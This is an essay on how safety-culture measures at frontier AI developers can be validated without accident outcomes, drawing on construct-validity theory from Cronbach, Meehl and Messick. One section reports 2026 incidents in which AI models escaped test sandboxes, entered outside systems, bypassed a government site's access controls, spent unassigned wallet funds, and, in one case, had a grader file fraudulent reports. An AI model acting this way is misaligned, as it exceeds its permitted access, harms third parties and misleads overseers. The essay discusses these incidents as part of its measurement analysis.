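# Validating measures of safety culture at frontier AI developers without accident outcomes

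## Safety culture at AI developers and the missing accident record

Safety culture is the set of shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how an organization treats safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as output, cost or speed. The term comes from the nuclear industry and later spread to hospitals, airlines and construction firms. People now also apply it to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Comparing safety culture across these companies, or tracking it at one of them over time, requires a way to measure it. The usual way to check such a measure is to see whether organizations that score well go on to have fewer accidents. No AI developer has had the kind of accident that matters most here, so whoever builds a measure for them needs another way to check it.

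### What the term means

An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The phrase spread before people agreed on its meaning, and five years later the group tried to define it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). *Safety Culture* defines the phrase as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that give plant safety overriding priority, so that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The group acknowledged that a trait such as a questioning attitude is intangible, and proposed judging it by tangible results, such as a policy that puts safety above production schedules or an internal safety unit that reports to senior management. It also expected managers who read a description of a good safety culture to respond, "But this is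 what we do already".

Later official definitions differ more in wording than in substance. Branch and Olson (2011), in *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions*, written for the US nuclear regulator, compared five of them and found broad agreement on leadership, personal responsibility, learning and trust. INPO, the American nuclear operators' own institute, centers its definition in *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) on a commitment to "emphasize safety over competing goals". INPO also compares a group's culture to a person's character, which is a good comparison for measurement because people can't observe character directly. They infer it from what someone says and does, and they are sometimes wrong. Psychologists call this kind of attribute a construct.

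Sherratt, Szabo and Hallowell (2025) complain in *Seeking a scientific and pragmatic approach to safety culture* that the field still has no agreed definition of safety culture, and that writers keep adding components until the term covers everything to do with safety. They would drop the term and study the components separately. Their objection is strong because no finding can count against a score that can mean anything. But researchers can keep the term if whoever proposes a measure says what its score means, narrowly enough that the claim could turn out false.

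Sherratt and colleagues would keep safety climate as one of the components, meaning what staff say at one moment about the priority safety gets. Griffin and Curcuruto's review traces the idea to a 1980 definition by the psychologist Dov Zohar, who meant workers' shared picture of safety in their organization. Mearns and Flin (1999), in *Assessing the state of organizational safety*, call climate a "snapshot" and culture a more enduring trait. If the staff of an AI lab agree in March that safety comes first, the lab has a good safety climate in March. Whether the same people would hold back a finished model in June, with a rival about to launch, is a question about culture, and their March answers are only part of the evidence.

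The distinction carries over into method. Researchers study culture through observation and interviews and climate through questionnaires, as Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2018) put it. In practice there are three ways to measure either:

- **Surveys** ask staff how far they agree with a list of statements. They are cheap and produce numbers, and Branch and Olson found them to be the most common method.
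- **Interviews**, often combined with observation on site, are slower and depend more on the interviewer, but they can bring out assumptions that no questionnaire asks about.
- **Behavioural records** are the traces of ordinary work: concerns that staff raised, repairs that waited, money spent on testing, launches that managers postponed. Nobody has to answer a question, but each of these has causes other than culture.

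A list of a company's policies is a poor substitute for any of these three methods. Standard safety management systems seem to have been in place at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where inspectors found a badly degraded reactor vessel head in 2002. Branch and Olson cite the case as a sign that complacency can bring a plant close to failure even with such systems. They also caution that a culture's deepest assumptions are not plainly visible in behaviour or reliably revealed by what individuals report, a problem for all three methods.

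### Checking a measure against accidents

In an industry with plenty of accidents, a researcher can test a measure against a criterion, meaning an accepted outside outcome. Suppose a researcher surveys six construction sites and then counts injuries over the following year. (These figures are invented, and tidier than real ones would be.)

| Site | Climate score, 1 to 5 | Injuries per 100 workers, following year |
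|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8 | 6 |
| B | 3.1 | 7 |
| C | 3.4 | 4 |
| D | 3.6 | 5 |
| E | 3.9 | 2 |
| F | 4.2 | 3 |

The correlation, *r*, is a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how closely two sets of figures follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a site's score, y is its injury rate, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, 3.5 and 4.5. Site A's score is 0.7 below average and its injury rate is 1.5 above average, so it contributes −0.7 × 1.5 = −1.05 to the numerator. The six sites' contributions add up to −4.0. The denominator is √(1.32 × 17.5), or about 4.81, so r is about −0.83. Sites with better scores had markedly lower injury rates, as the survey's author hoped. Checking a survey against an outcome in this way is called criterion validation. The survey should come before the injuries, because an accident changes what staff say about safety, and a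 survey taken afterwards might only reflect the accident.

Reliability is a separate property: the consistency of a measure. Would site C score 3.4 again next week if nothing had changed? Do questions about the same thing draw similar answers? A questionnaire can pass on both counts and still measure the wrong thing, such as how much people like their boss. Low reliability does limit what criterion validation can show, though, because random error in either set of figures pulls the correlation towards zero. The standard formula is

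observed r = true r × √(reliability of the measure × reliability of the criterion)

If the true correlation between survey scores and injury counts is −0.60, and the reliabilities are 0.8 for the survey and 0.5 for the counts, the researcher should expect to observe a correlation of about −0.38. Injury counts tend to have low reliability because accidents are partly luck. A site with two injuries this year may have five next year even if everyone works the same way. Counts of rarer accidents are even less reliable.

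### Why AI developers have no such criterion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous model capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. No AI developer has had an accident of that size. If AI companies replaced the construction sites in the table, the last column would be zero in every row. Every deviation from the average would then also be zero, so the correlation formula would divide zero by zero and the correlation would be undefined.

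A single catastrophe would hardly make up for the missing accident record. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the correlation between safety culture scores and accidents would depend entirely on one company's score. The evidence would also come too late, since the measure is meant to give warning while there is still time to act.

Past disasters give some reason to think that warning signs exist before an accident. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reviewed disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and concluded that people had known of the hazards and that organizations had failed to act on them. (They are concerned with AI systems already in use and have little patience with talk of existential risk from future AI.) INPO likewise traces Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Davis-Besse and Fukushima largely to what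 people at the plants took for granted. These histories are a reason to measure safety culture, but they cannot validate a measure of it, because the investigators knew the outcome before they judged the culture, and accident inquiries do not examine plants with similar habits where nothing went wrong.

### The incidents of 2026

An obvious objection is that smaller accidents have happened, quite a lot of them, and that these could fill the empty column.

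On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organizations during hacking exercises (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed, and reported that a wider search of some 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a case that the UK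 AI Security Institute had meanwhile reported from its own testing, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

OpenAI's list of incidents grew in stages. Its agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company had decided not to disclose the case because it resembled ones already shared, and the public learned of it from outside researchers. Researchers also identified at least 12 more websites that the agents had reached (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). OpenAI then adopted a disclosure framework and published six cases under it (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, Fortune). By mid-October the total had reached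 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case, a model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Not all 19 cases involved entering outside systems. In one, an automated grader tried to file fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

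So why not count each company's incidents and correlate the counts with its culture score? The trouble is in how a published count comes about:

published count = incidents per run × number of runs × share detected × share disclosed

A good safety culture should lower the incident rate, but it should also raise the shares of incidents that a company detects and discloses, which increases the published count. Suppose company A has 10 incidents, detects 8 and publishes all 8, while company B has 40, detects 8 and publishes 4. Company A has a quarter as many incidents as company B but twice the published count. If culture scores rose with published incident counts, the measure could therefore have failed or worked very well. Hospital reporting rates are hard to interpret for the same reason.

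The events of 2026 show that the share of incidents that companies detect can vary greatly, and that a company that never searched would still have a clean record. Anthropic had counted no such break-ins before it began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, although the earliest was about six months old. Neither of the first two affected organizations it reached had noticed anything. Forlini reports that OpenAI learned of three of the four cases it published in October only in August or September, though all four had occurred in June.

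Disclosure varies at least as much, partly because the rules leave room for it. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents doesn't fit cleanly into either category, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a tally by the independent evaluation organization METR, 21 of the 24 incidents taken from public sources came from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany its model releases) and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. It is far more likely that Anthropic had published more detail than that it was seven times as accident-prone as OpenAI.

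Dividing incidents by the number of runs would correct for exposure, but no one knows which runs to count. For Anthropic in the same year, three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million. OpenAI does not appear to have published comparable figures. Runs also differ in risk. A model in a hacking exercise with its safeguards switched off has far more opportunity to do damage than one summarizing documents, and a more capable model can escape where a weaker one would get stuck. All four of Anthropic's incidents also took place in exercises built by one outside partner, so they look more like one weakness that showed up four times than four independent accidents.

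Even the unit for counting incidents is open to choice. One could count OpenAI's 19 cases or the more than 100 organizations that it had notified of misaligned agent activity by September 26, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The classification of an incident can also change. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure in the model's own conduct. In September, after studying the transcripts more closely, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and called the behaviour misaligned. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but a construction injury such as a broken leg would not have changed category between July and September.

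Incident counts made entirely by outsiders would avoid part of this problem, since the researchers who found the wiki edits did not depend on OpenAI's willingness to look for incidents or disclose them. But outsiders mostly see what agents leave on public websites, and the differences in exposure would remain. Anyone using these counts would also have to defend the assumption that whatever prevents small incidents also prevents catastrophes.

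The incidents do provide a record of conduct, including how soon a company searched, whom it told, and whether it revised its first account. Anthropic, for example, halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the suspicious transcripts. But such conduct is a sign of culture that itself needs interpreting, whereas a criterion would provide an independent check on the interpretation. Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1950s with attributes such as anxiety, which have no accepted outcome to test a measure against. They instead tested measures against a nomological network, a set of relations stated in advance. It is an open question which relations could be stated for safety culture at an AI developer with enough confidence that a failed prediction would count against the measure.

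## How a measure can be validated without a criterion: Cronbach, Meehl and Messick

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association set out what researchers should investigate about a psychological test before publishing it. The committee introduced the term "construct validity" for the evidence a test needs when there is no outcome to check its scores against, as with tests of anxiety or latent hostility. Cronbach and Meehl, who had both served on the committee, explained the term and how to gather the evidence in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

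The committee recognized four types of validity. Two of them, predictive and concurrent validity, are forms of criterion validation. The outcome comes after the test in predictive validity and at the same time in concurrent validity. A test has content validity if its questions are a fair sample of some agreed body of material, such as the words on a spelling list. Construct validity applies when nobody accepts any outcome or body of material as a full definition of what the test should measure. This is true of a safety culture survey at an AI developer, because there is no accident record and researchers do not agree on which topics the survey should sample.

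Even where a criterion exists, it may be no better than the test. Suppose a researcher treats one detail of how patients copy a figure of dots as a sign of compulsive rigidity, and checks it against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist explains that one patient was easygoing but had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, which tipped the rating towards "rigid". Cronbach and Meehl saw no reason to treat straightening a blotter as better evidence of rigidity than the way a patient copies dots. An outside expert's opinion of a lab's safety culture has the same weakness, since it also rests on whatever the expert happened to notice.

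### The anxiety example

Cronbach and Meehl explained the method with an invented test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. But if the test's author also claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition, because ambitious students would sweat at the news too.

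Further studies can distinguish between the two interpretations. In the example, X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of a student's tenseness, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair a student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. Average scores are highest among patients with a diagnosed anxiety state, followed by those with reactive depression, "normal" people, and people diagnosed as psychopathic. Ambition might explain the sweating, but it hardly explains the correlation with impairment under shock or the order of the groups.

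X also has negligible correlations with social class, vocational aim and value-orientation. These near-zero results are as informative as the large correlations because they suggest that X does not measure ambition, which should be related to such variables. Cronbach and Meehl would then have "substantial confidence" that X measures proneness to anxiety, provided that the theory of anxiety accounts for the positive correlations and does not predict correlations where the researchers found none.

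Safety culture surveys have a version of the ambition problem. Staff who admire their company may agree with every favourable statement about it, including those about safety, so a high score could reflect either safety culture or general admiration. Correlations with other favourable opinions cannot resolve this doubt, however many a researcher collects. The researcher needs a variable that should relate differently to the scores under each interpretation.

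### The nomological network

The example reflects Cronbach and Meehl's view that making clear what something is, such as anxiety, means stating the laws in which it occurs. They called an interlocking set of such laws a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. The laws may be statistical tendencies, and they can link one observable thing to another, a construct to something observable, or two constructs.

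A construct is admissible only if at least some of the laws it appears in involve things that people can observe. Researchers learn more about it by adding laws or making the existing ones more definite. An addition is justified if it yields predictions that turn out to be true, or if it reduces the number of laws needed to predict the same observations. When an observation does not fit, researchers have some freedom in choosing which part of the network of laws to change. Two very different procedures can measure the same construct if the network connects both to it. Physicists, for example, speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory, though no single instrument could measure both.

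Temperature also shows how a measure can become more trusted than the standard people first judged it by. People first judged temperature by touch, and a column of mercury was of interest because its height roughly matched what they felt. Observers then found that they agreed with one another more closely when they read the mercury, and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Today nobody rejects a thermometer because its reading differs from how hot something feels. Similarly, a safety culture survey could start from insiders' rough judgements and eventually become more trustworthy than those judgements, but only if it produced similar regularities.

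Networks in psychology are much sketchier than in physics, as Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged. Their example was a personality scale called Pd, for "psychopathic deviate", which was derived from hospital patients. Hunters in Minnesota who had carelessly shot someone scored high on it, as did professional actors and students who later dropped out of high school. The trait is clearly not just a tendency to have hunting accidents, and it is hard to write any definition that covers both the hunters and the actors. Yet clinicians who knew the scale could guess all of these results. Correct predictions about such different groups are stronger evidence than correct predictions about several similar ones, because each draws on a different part of the network and a rival theory would have to explain them all.

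### Five kinds of study

Cronbach and Meehl described five kinds of study that can test a network. One compares groups that should differ. For example, the psychologists Thurstone and Chave showed that church members and people who never went to church scored differently on their scale of attitudes towards the church. If the groups had scored alike, the scale's validity would have been in serious doubt. Complete separation would also have been suspicious, since some people attend church without enthusiasm. Similarly, if every safety researcher at a lab scored higher than every product engineer on a safety culture survey, the survey would mostly be measuring people's jobs.

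Researchers can also correlate several tests with one another. Two tests of the same construct should agree. If they do not, that result alone does not show whether the first test is flawed, the second is flawed, or the two do not measure the same thing. Correlations among more tests help, and factor analysis, a statistical technique for identifying a few dimensions that underlie many correlations, can suggest how to divide the construct into parts.

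Studies of internal structure look at how the questions within one test relate to each other. Cronbach and Meehl accepted high internal consistency as evidence of validity only where the theory calls for it, though many test manuals present it as such evidence. Twenty rewordings of "my manager cares about safety" would be very consistent but would miss nearly every other aspect of safety culture. The pattern of answers can also show that a test is picking up something it was not meant to measure. On one test of data interpretation, scores depended heavily on a person's tendency to tick "probably true" instead of "certainly true", whatever the question.

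A fourth approach follows scores over time. Whether scores should stay stable depends on the theory, so deliberately changing something between tests is more powerful than simply retesting. Researchers have given people the same test with instructions to tell the truth and with instructions to make themselves look good to an employer. If scores differ widely between the two, there is a limit to what they can reveal about the person. This is a clear risk for a survey of AI lab staff who doubt that their answers are anonymous. Coaching is another useful intervention. If it improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, the test has responded to a real improvement, but if only the scores improve, the test is a poor measure.

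Finally, researchers can study how people answer. Someone who watches students take a mathematics test may find that they often misread the questions, so a low score may reflect misreading rather than weak mathematics. For a safety survey, a researcher can ask staff what they had in mind when they answered, or include a nonsense item and see whether they answer it.

### How much of a score reflects the construct

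Cronbach and Meehl thought that a researcher should state how valid a test is, rather than just declare it valid. By this they meant estimating what share of the variance (the spread in people's scores) comes from the construct. They expected that researchers could rarely determine this share exactly but could often put bounds on it. Researchers can calculate the bounds from correlations, because the square of a correlation is the share of variance that two variables have in common.

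Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a creativity test, where creativity is defined as independent of knowledge. The test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge and 0.60 with performance on a practical problem that requires some creativity.

irrelevant share ≥ 0.40² = 0.16, so the share due to creativity is at most 1 − 0.16 = 0.84

share due to creativity ≥ 0.60² = 0.36

Creativity therefore accounts for between 36 and 84 per cent of the reliable variance in the test. The lower figure is a minimum because the practical problem is an imperfect sign of creativity, which weakens its correlation with the test. That figure is also tentative, because some of the 36 per cent would be due to persistence if persistence helps people do well on both the problem and the test. More studies would narrow the range.

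The upper bound depends on how the construct is defined. Creativity was defined to exclude knowledge, so everything the test shared with arithmetic was contamination. Safety culture is harder to separate from enthusiasm for the company, because people may well be prouder of an employer that takes safety seriously. A correlation of 0.40 between the two would therefore not prove that 16 per cent of the variance in culture scores is contamination. To calculate such a bound for safety culture, researchers must first specify how much overlap with enthusiasm is legitimate.

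### What a failed prediction means

Suppose a researcher expects teams that score high on a safety culture survey to delay more launches over safety problems, but finds no difference. Cronbach and Meehl listed three possible explanations for such a result. The survey may not measure safety culture. The theory may be wrong, perhaps because executives make the launch decisions and a team's culture has little influence on them. Or the study may have been a poor test, with too few launches to detect a difference.

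The result alone doesn't show which reading is right. If earlier research has confirmed the theory many times, the survey is probably at fault, but if the survey has a long record of successful predictions, the theory should be revised or rejected. Most cases in psychology fell between these extremes in 1955. Safety culture at AI labs is far from both, because neither the surveys nor the theory has much of a record there.

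Test developers and test users should respond differently when a study fails to support the test. Developers may decide that the theory is wrong and change it, for instance by splitting one construct into two. They must then test the revised theory on fresh data, normally before publishing it, to avoid fitting it to the first sample. Users have no reason to gamble on the revision. For them, a sound negative study is a "stop sign", and the burden of proof stays on the test. A lab's board that received such a result could still treat a team's low score as a reason to look more closely, but it should not base any decision on the score alone.

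### Messick's unified view

By the 1980s, test publishers were choosing whichever type of validity was easiest to show. *Evaluating Test Validity* (Shepard, 1993) describes how measurement theorists came to reject this approach and treat construct validity as the whole of validity. Forty years after Cronbach and Meehl, Messick summarized this unified view in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. He wrote that validity is a property of what scores mean and of the actions people take based on them, not of the test itself. The same survey can therefore support one conclusion but not another. American professional bodies in education and psychology have since adopted a similar position. Their joint standards, quoted in *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016), define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores "for proposed uses of tests".

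Cronbach and Meehl had defined a construct as an attribute of people. Messick also allowed scores to describe groups and institutions, a smaller change that a culture measure depends on. He used "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour, including observations and ratings. On this reading, the same standards apply to a questionnaire, an interviewer's judgement and a count of postponed launches.

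He divided construct validity into six aspects. They are not alternatives, and anyone who leaves one out owes an argument for the omission.

| Aspect | What it concerns | Example for a safety culture survey |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the questions cover the important parts of the construct | Are there questions about launch pressure as well as about training? |
| Substantive | Whether respondents think in the way the theory assumes | Do staff have harm from AI models in mind, or accidents in the office? |
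| Structural | Whether the scoring matches the structure of the construct | Should good training make up for ignored test results? |
| Generalizability | Whether scores mean the same across groups, settings and times | Does a 4 from a research team mean the same as a 4 from a sales team? |
| External | Whether scores relate to other measures as the theory expects | Do high-scoring teams raise more of the problems they notice? |
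| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores, and whether faults in the measure cause any harm | Do managers coach staff on their answers? |

(Specialists disagree about whether consequences belong on this list.)

Two main threats apply to all six aspects of validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a measure leaves out something important. For example, a safety culture survey might ask about reporting but never about deadlines. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct moves the scores, in either direction. Fear of being identified might raise scores at a lab where staff think badly of its safety, while a survey written in difficult English might distort scores wherever many staff speak it as a second language. Messick expected both threats in every assessment. He also warned that people disagree about what is irrelevant. Skill at explaining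 mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the construct if the test is meant to measure a broader "mathematical power".

Messick addressed the missing criterion directly. Researchers may have to forgo criterion studies, he wrote, because samples are small, because the criterion is unreliable or contaminated, or because scores vary too little. Frontier AI developers present the first two problems, and possibly the third. Shepard's 1993 example of the third is a written driving test, which would hardly predict safe driving among people who have all passed it. The size of this effect follows from a standard formula:

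r among the narrower group = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation in the wider population, and u is the narrower group's spread in scores divided by the wider population's. If culture scores correlated 0.50 with some outcome across all technology companies, and scores at frontier labs varied half as much, the correlation among the labs would be about 0.28. In such cases Messick would still have researchers do the rest of the validation work, put more weight on that other evidence, and make a "compelling argument" that it justifies the interpretation and use of the scores.

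### Predictions for an AI lab

In practice, researchers often skip the argument. Shepard's 1993 review quotes Cronbach's complaint that test manuals "rake together miscellaneous correlations" and seldom check a rival explanation. *Rethinking the Subjective Units of Distress Scale*, a 2025 paper on a clinical rating scale, calls this habit by its established name, the weak programme of construct validation. In the strong programme, researchers start with a theory and a definition, and only then look at correlations.

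Predictions should come before the results because almost any correlation looks reasonable afterwards. Either many or few safety reports from a team can be read as a good sign, and the same is true of the incidents a company publishes. To prevent this, *On Nomological Validity and Auxiliary Assumptions*, a paper on theories of health behaviour, recommends that researchers state in advance each relation they expect and its direction, give an expected size or range wherever they can, and list the background assumptions behind each prediction. The size or range is needed because, in a large sample, a correlation can be statistically significant but too small to be useful.

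There are too few frontier developers for correlations across companies to be useful. With six companies, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.61 to 0.91, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive. With sixty teams, the interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.59. The predictions in the table therefore compare teams or projects inside a lab, or one lab at two times. The predicted sizes are judgements, and someone with a better theory could defend different ones.

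| Correlate | Predicted sign and size | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting: the share of known safety problems that a team's own staff had raised | Positive, r from 0.30 to 0.50; no prediction for the raw number of reports | Some teams have easier reporting channels, or problems that are easier to spot |
| Resources: the share of a project's staff time and computing power that goes to safety testing | Positive, r from 0.20 to 0.40 among projects of similar risk | A law, a customer or a company-wide rule requires the testing |
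| Launch decisions: how often a team delays or changes a launch when tests leave a serious problem open | Positive, r from 0.20 to 0.40 | The product was not ready anyway, or no competitor was close |
| Team differences: safety teams against product teams, on questions about the team's own practice | Safety teams higher by 0.3 to 0.8 standard deviations, with overlap | The questions describe what safety staff do for a living |
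| Response to shocks: scores before and after an event that should weaken safety's standing, such as leaders overruling a safety objection | A fall of 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations; little change after an unrelated upset | Morale fell in general |
| Engagement: how enthusiastic staff are about the company and their work | Positive, r from 0.20 to 0.50, and lower than the correlation between two different measures of safety culture | Staff who like the company praise everything about it |

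The upper ends of the ranges are modest because behavioural records, like injury counts, are noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero.

In the engagement row, a larger correlation counts against the survey. A correlation of 0.75 would suggest that the survey largely measures how much people like working there. A correlation of zero would also be odd, because good safety practice probably makes people somewhat prouder of their employer.

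Each prediction should also be stated with its assumptions. The launch prediction depends on teams having some say over launches. All the predictions depend on staff believing that the survey is anonymous. The prediction about shocks also depends on roughly the same people answering both times, because the average score could rise if the most worried staff resign after the shock.

A rival explanation may be convincing for one row and fail on the others. If the survey actually measures enthusiasm, for example, scores should follow engagement very closely, fall after any upset (even a cut in bonuses), and have little to do with which launches a team delays. If all six predictions hold, a critic would need a different explanation for nearly every row to dismiss them all.

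### Whether safety culture causes the answers

Some critics would not accept a measure as valid even if every prediction held. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A network of correlations does not by itself show that either condition holds. They want validation research to study "the processes that convey the effect of the measured attribute" to the scores, rather than the attribute's relations with other attributes. *Primacy of theory?*, a 2024 comparison of the two positions, traces the disagreement to philosophy. On a positivist reading of Cronbach and Meehl, a test can count as valid when the observed relations match the theoretical ones, whether or not the attribute is real.

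The objection is especially strong for safety culture, because the predicted pattern could arise without a single underlying attribute. In *Deconstructing the construct*, Schmittmann, Cramer, Borsboom and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an attribute can relate to its signs. It can be their common cause, as an infection causes both fever and aches. It can be their common effect, an index composed of the signs. Or it can be a name for a system in which the signs affect each other. Safety culture could be the third kind. Suppose an engineer reports a flaw, a manager fixes it, colleagues notice and report more, and someone who sees the backlog of reports then pays for more testing. Reporting, fixes and testing would correlate even though no hidden quantity called safety culture had caused them.

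These possibilities imply different effects of an intervention. Suppose a lab makes reporting compulsory and changes nothing else. If the signs share a common cause, testing budgets and launch decisions should stay the same, since reporting was only a symptom. If the signs influence one another, the budgets and decisions should eventually change. If safety culture is only an index, the total rises because one of its parts did, and there is no reason to expect the parts to correlate.

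Defenders of the older method can point out that it already allowed for causal evidence. Cronbach and Meehl included studies of process and experiments, and Messick thought that direct probes of how people arrive at their answers were possibly the most illuminating evidence. A causal claim also implies correlations, so a failed prediction can count against the claim, although a successful one cannot prove it. Borsboom and colleagues seem right about what validity is, but a researcher with access to sixty teams for three months still needs a starting point, and testing predicted correlations is one of the easier ways to find out that a survey is bad.

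The causal chain is longer for an organization than for an anxious student. Leaders make decisions, staff see some and hear about others, form a view of what the company really values, and choose how much of that view to reveal in a questionnaire. Researchers can study each link separately. The last link is perhaps the weakest at companies where staff have a lot of money or their careers at stake.

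### Whether a loose network can fail

*Primacy of theory?* describes two possible outcomes of a measurement under Cronbach and Meehl's method. The researcher either concludes that the test has construct validity or adjusts the network. A researcher determined to defend a test could adjust the network after every failure, and then no result would count against the test. Cronbach and Meehl complained that test authors were already offering "a finespun network of rationalizations" as if it were validation, and they held that nobody can maintain a claim against recurrent negative results. To guard against this, they required explicit predictions and fresh data. The safeguard works only if researchers follow it, and publishing a list of predicted effect sizes makes cheating easier to notice.

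*Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* makes the more radical proposal to drop nomological networks as outmoded and judge theories by how well they explain things. That would suit safety culture if the field had a good explanatory theory, such as an account of when and why people at AI labs keep quiet before a launch. Without one, researchers have to rely mainly on the correlations they expect to find.

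Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that most psychologists adopted the term "construct validity" but ignored the work it stood for. Few have ever quantified a nomological network, and many report only that a scale is reliable. Schimmack cites limited evidence that about 30 to 50 per cent of the variance in rating scales is valid, and doubts that a measure with less than 30 per cent valid variance has much practical use.

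Estimating that share takes at least three independent methods. The reason is simple algebra. Let a, b and c be the correlations of a survey, an interview rating and a behavioural record with the true state of a team's safety culture. If the three methods have nothing else in common, then

r(survey, interview) = a × b
r(survey, record) = a × c
r(interview, record) = b × c

With only the survey and the interview, a correlation of 0.40 could mean that both have mediocre validity (0.63 each) or that one is perfect and the other poor (1.00 and 0.40). Adding the record as a third method makes it possible to estimate the survey's validity, a, because a² = r(survey, interview) × r(survey, record) / r(interview, record). If these correlations are 0.48, 0.30 and 0.40 respectively, then a² = 0.48 × 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.36, and 36 per cent of the variance in survey scores is valid. The formula assumes that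 the methods' errors are independent, which is false if staff are equally guarded in interviews and on questionnaires. That shared caution might raise the first correlation from 0.48 to 0.60, and the estimate would rise to 45 per cent even though the survey was no better.

Schimmack quotes Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, who replied that he favours such modelling where the theory is strong enough, but that "in most areas of research, the required theory is lacking". Schimmack answers that researchers in industrial and organizational psychology have produced estimates with only rudimentary causal theories. This answer has some weight here because safety culture belongs to that field more than to any other, but those researchers had far more data than any AI lab has released about its staff.

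### Validation when people disagree about the construct

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "public validation is impossible" unless the users of a construct accept substantially the same network, a condition that safety culture does not obviously meet. For example, if one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, a study that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not.

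Sherratt and colleagues document a disagreement of this kind over safety culture. They find three models in the research. One treats culture as an organization's safety policies and procedures, which a researcher can check from documents. Another treats it as attitudes and behaviour, which surveys, interviews and observation can reach. In the third it consists of meanings that people build up together, and a researcher may have to live with a group for years to understand them. Now imagine an AI lab with an excellent written safety policy that its staff quietly ignore. On the first model its culture is good, and on the other two it is bad. Practitioners are no more united. When Sherratt and colleagues asked 516 people, mostly safety professionals and managers in North American construction, "What is safety culture?", more of them described something intangible, such as commitment, than something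 tangible, such as following procedures. (The respondents had volunteered, and the researchers do not generalize from them.)

They also object on logical grounds that researchers measure training, commitment and policies, combine the results and call the total safety culture, although a collection of parts is not necessarily the whole. This is a fair criticism of an index. It is less fair to a measure whose author treats the answers as signs of something that produces them, as a fever is a sign of an infection rather than part of it. To meet Borsboom and colleagues' standard, that author needs some evidence that the thing producing the answers exists.

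Cronbach and Meehl asked investigators to state their network clearly enough for others to accept or reject it, and they acknowledged that a reader who rejects the theory must validate the test anew. Investigators can therefore validate a measure while others dispute the theory behind it, though only people who accept the theory have reason to believe the result. The IAEA and INPO definitions of nuclear safety culture both put safety ahead of competing goals, and the predictions about launches and resources assume little more than that. Someone who thinks safety culture also includes trust, learning or emotional commitment can still accept those two predictions.

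An author can also claim to measure only safety climate, the component that Sherratt and colleagues would keep. That claim is much easier to defend, and the link between climate and launch decisions becomes a separate hypothesis that can fail without discrediting the survey. But a board or a regulator usually wants to know what the company will do under pressure, and a climate score indicates that only if the hypothesis holds.

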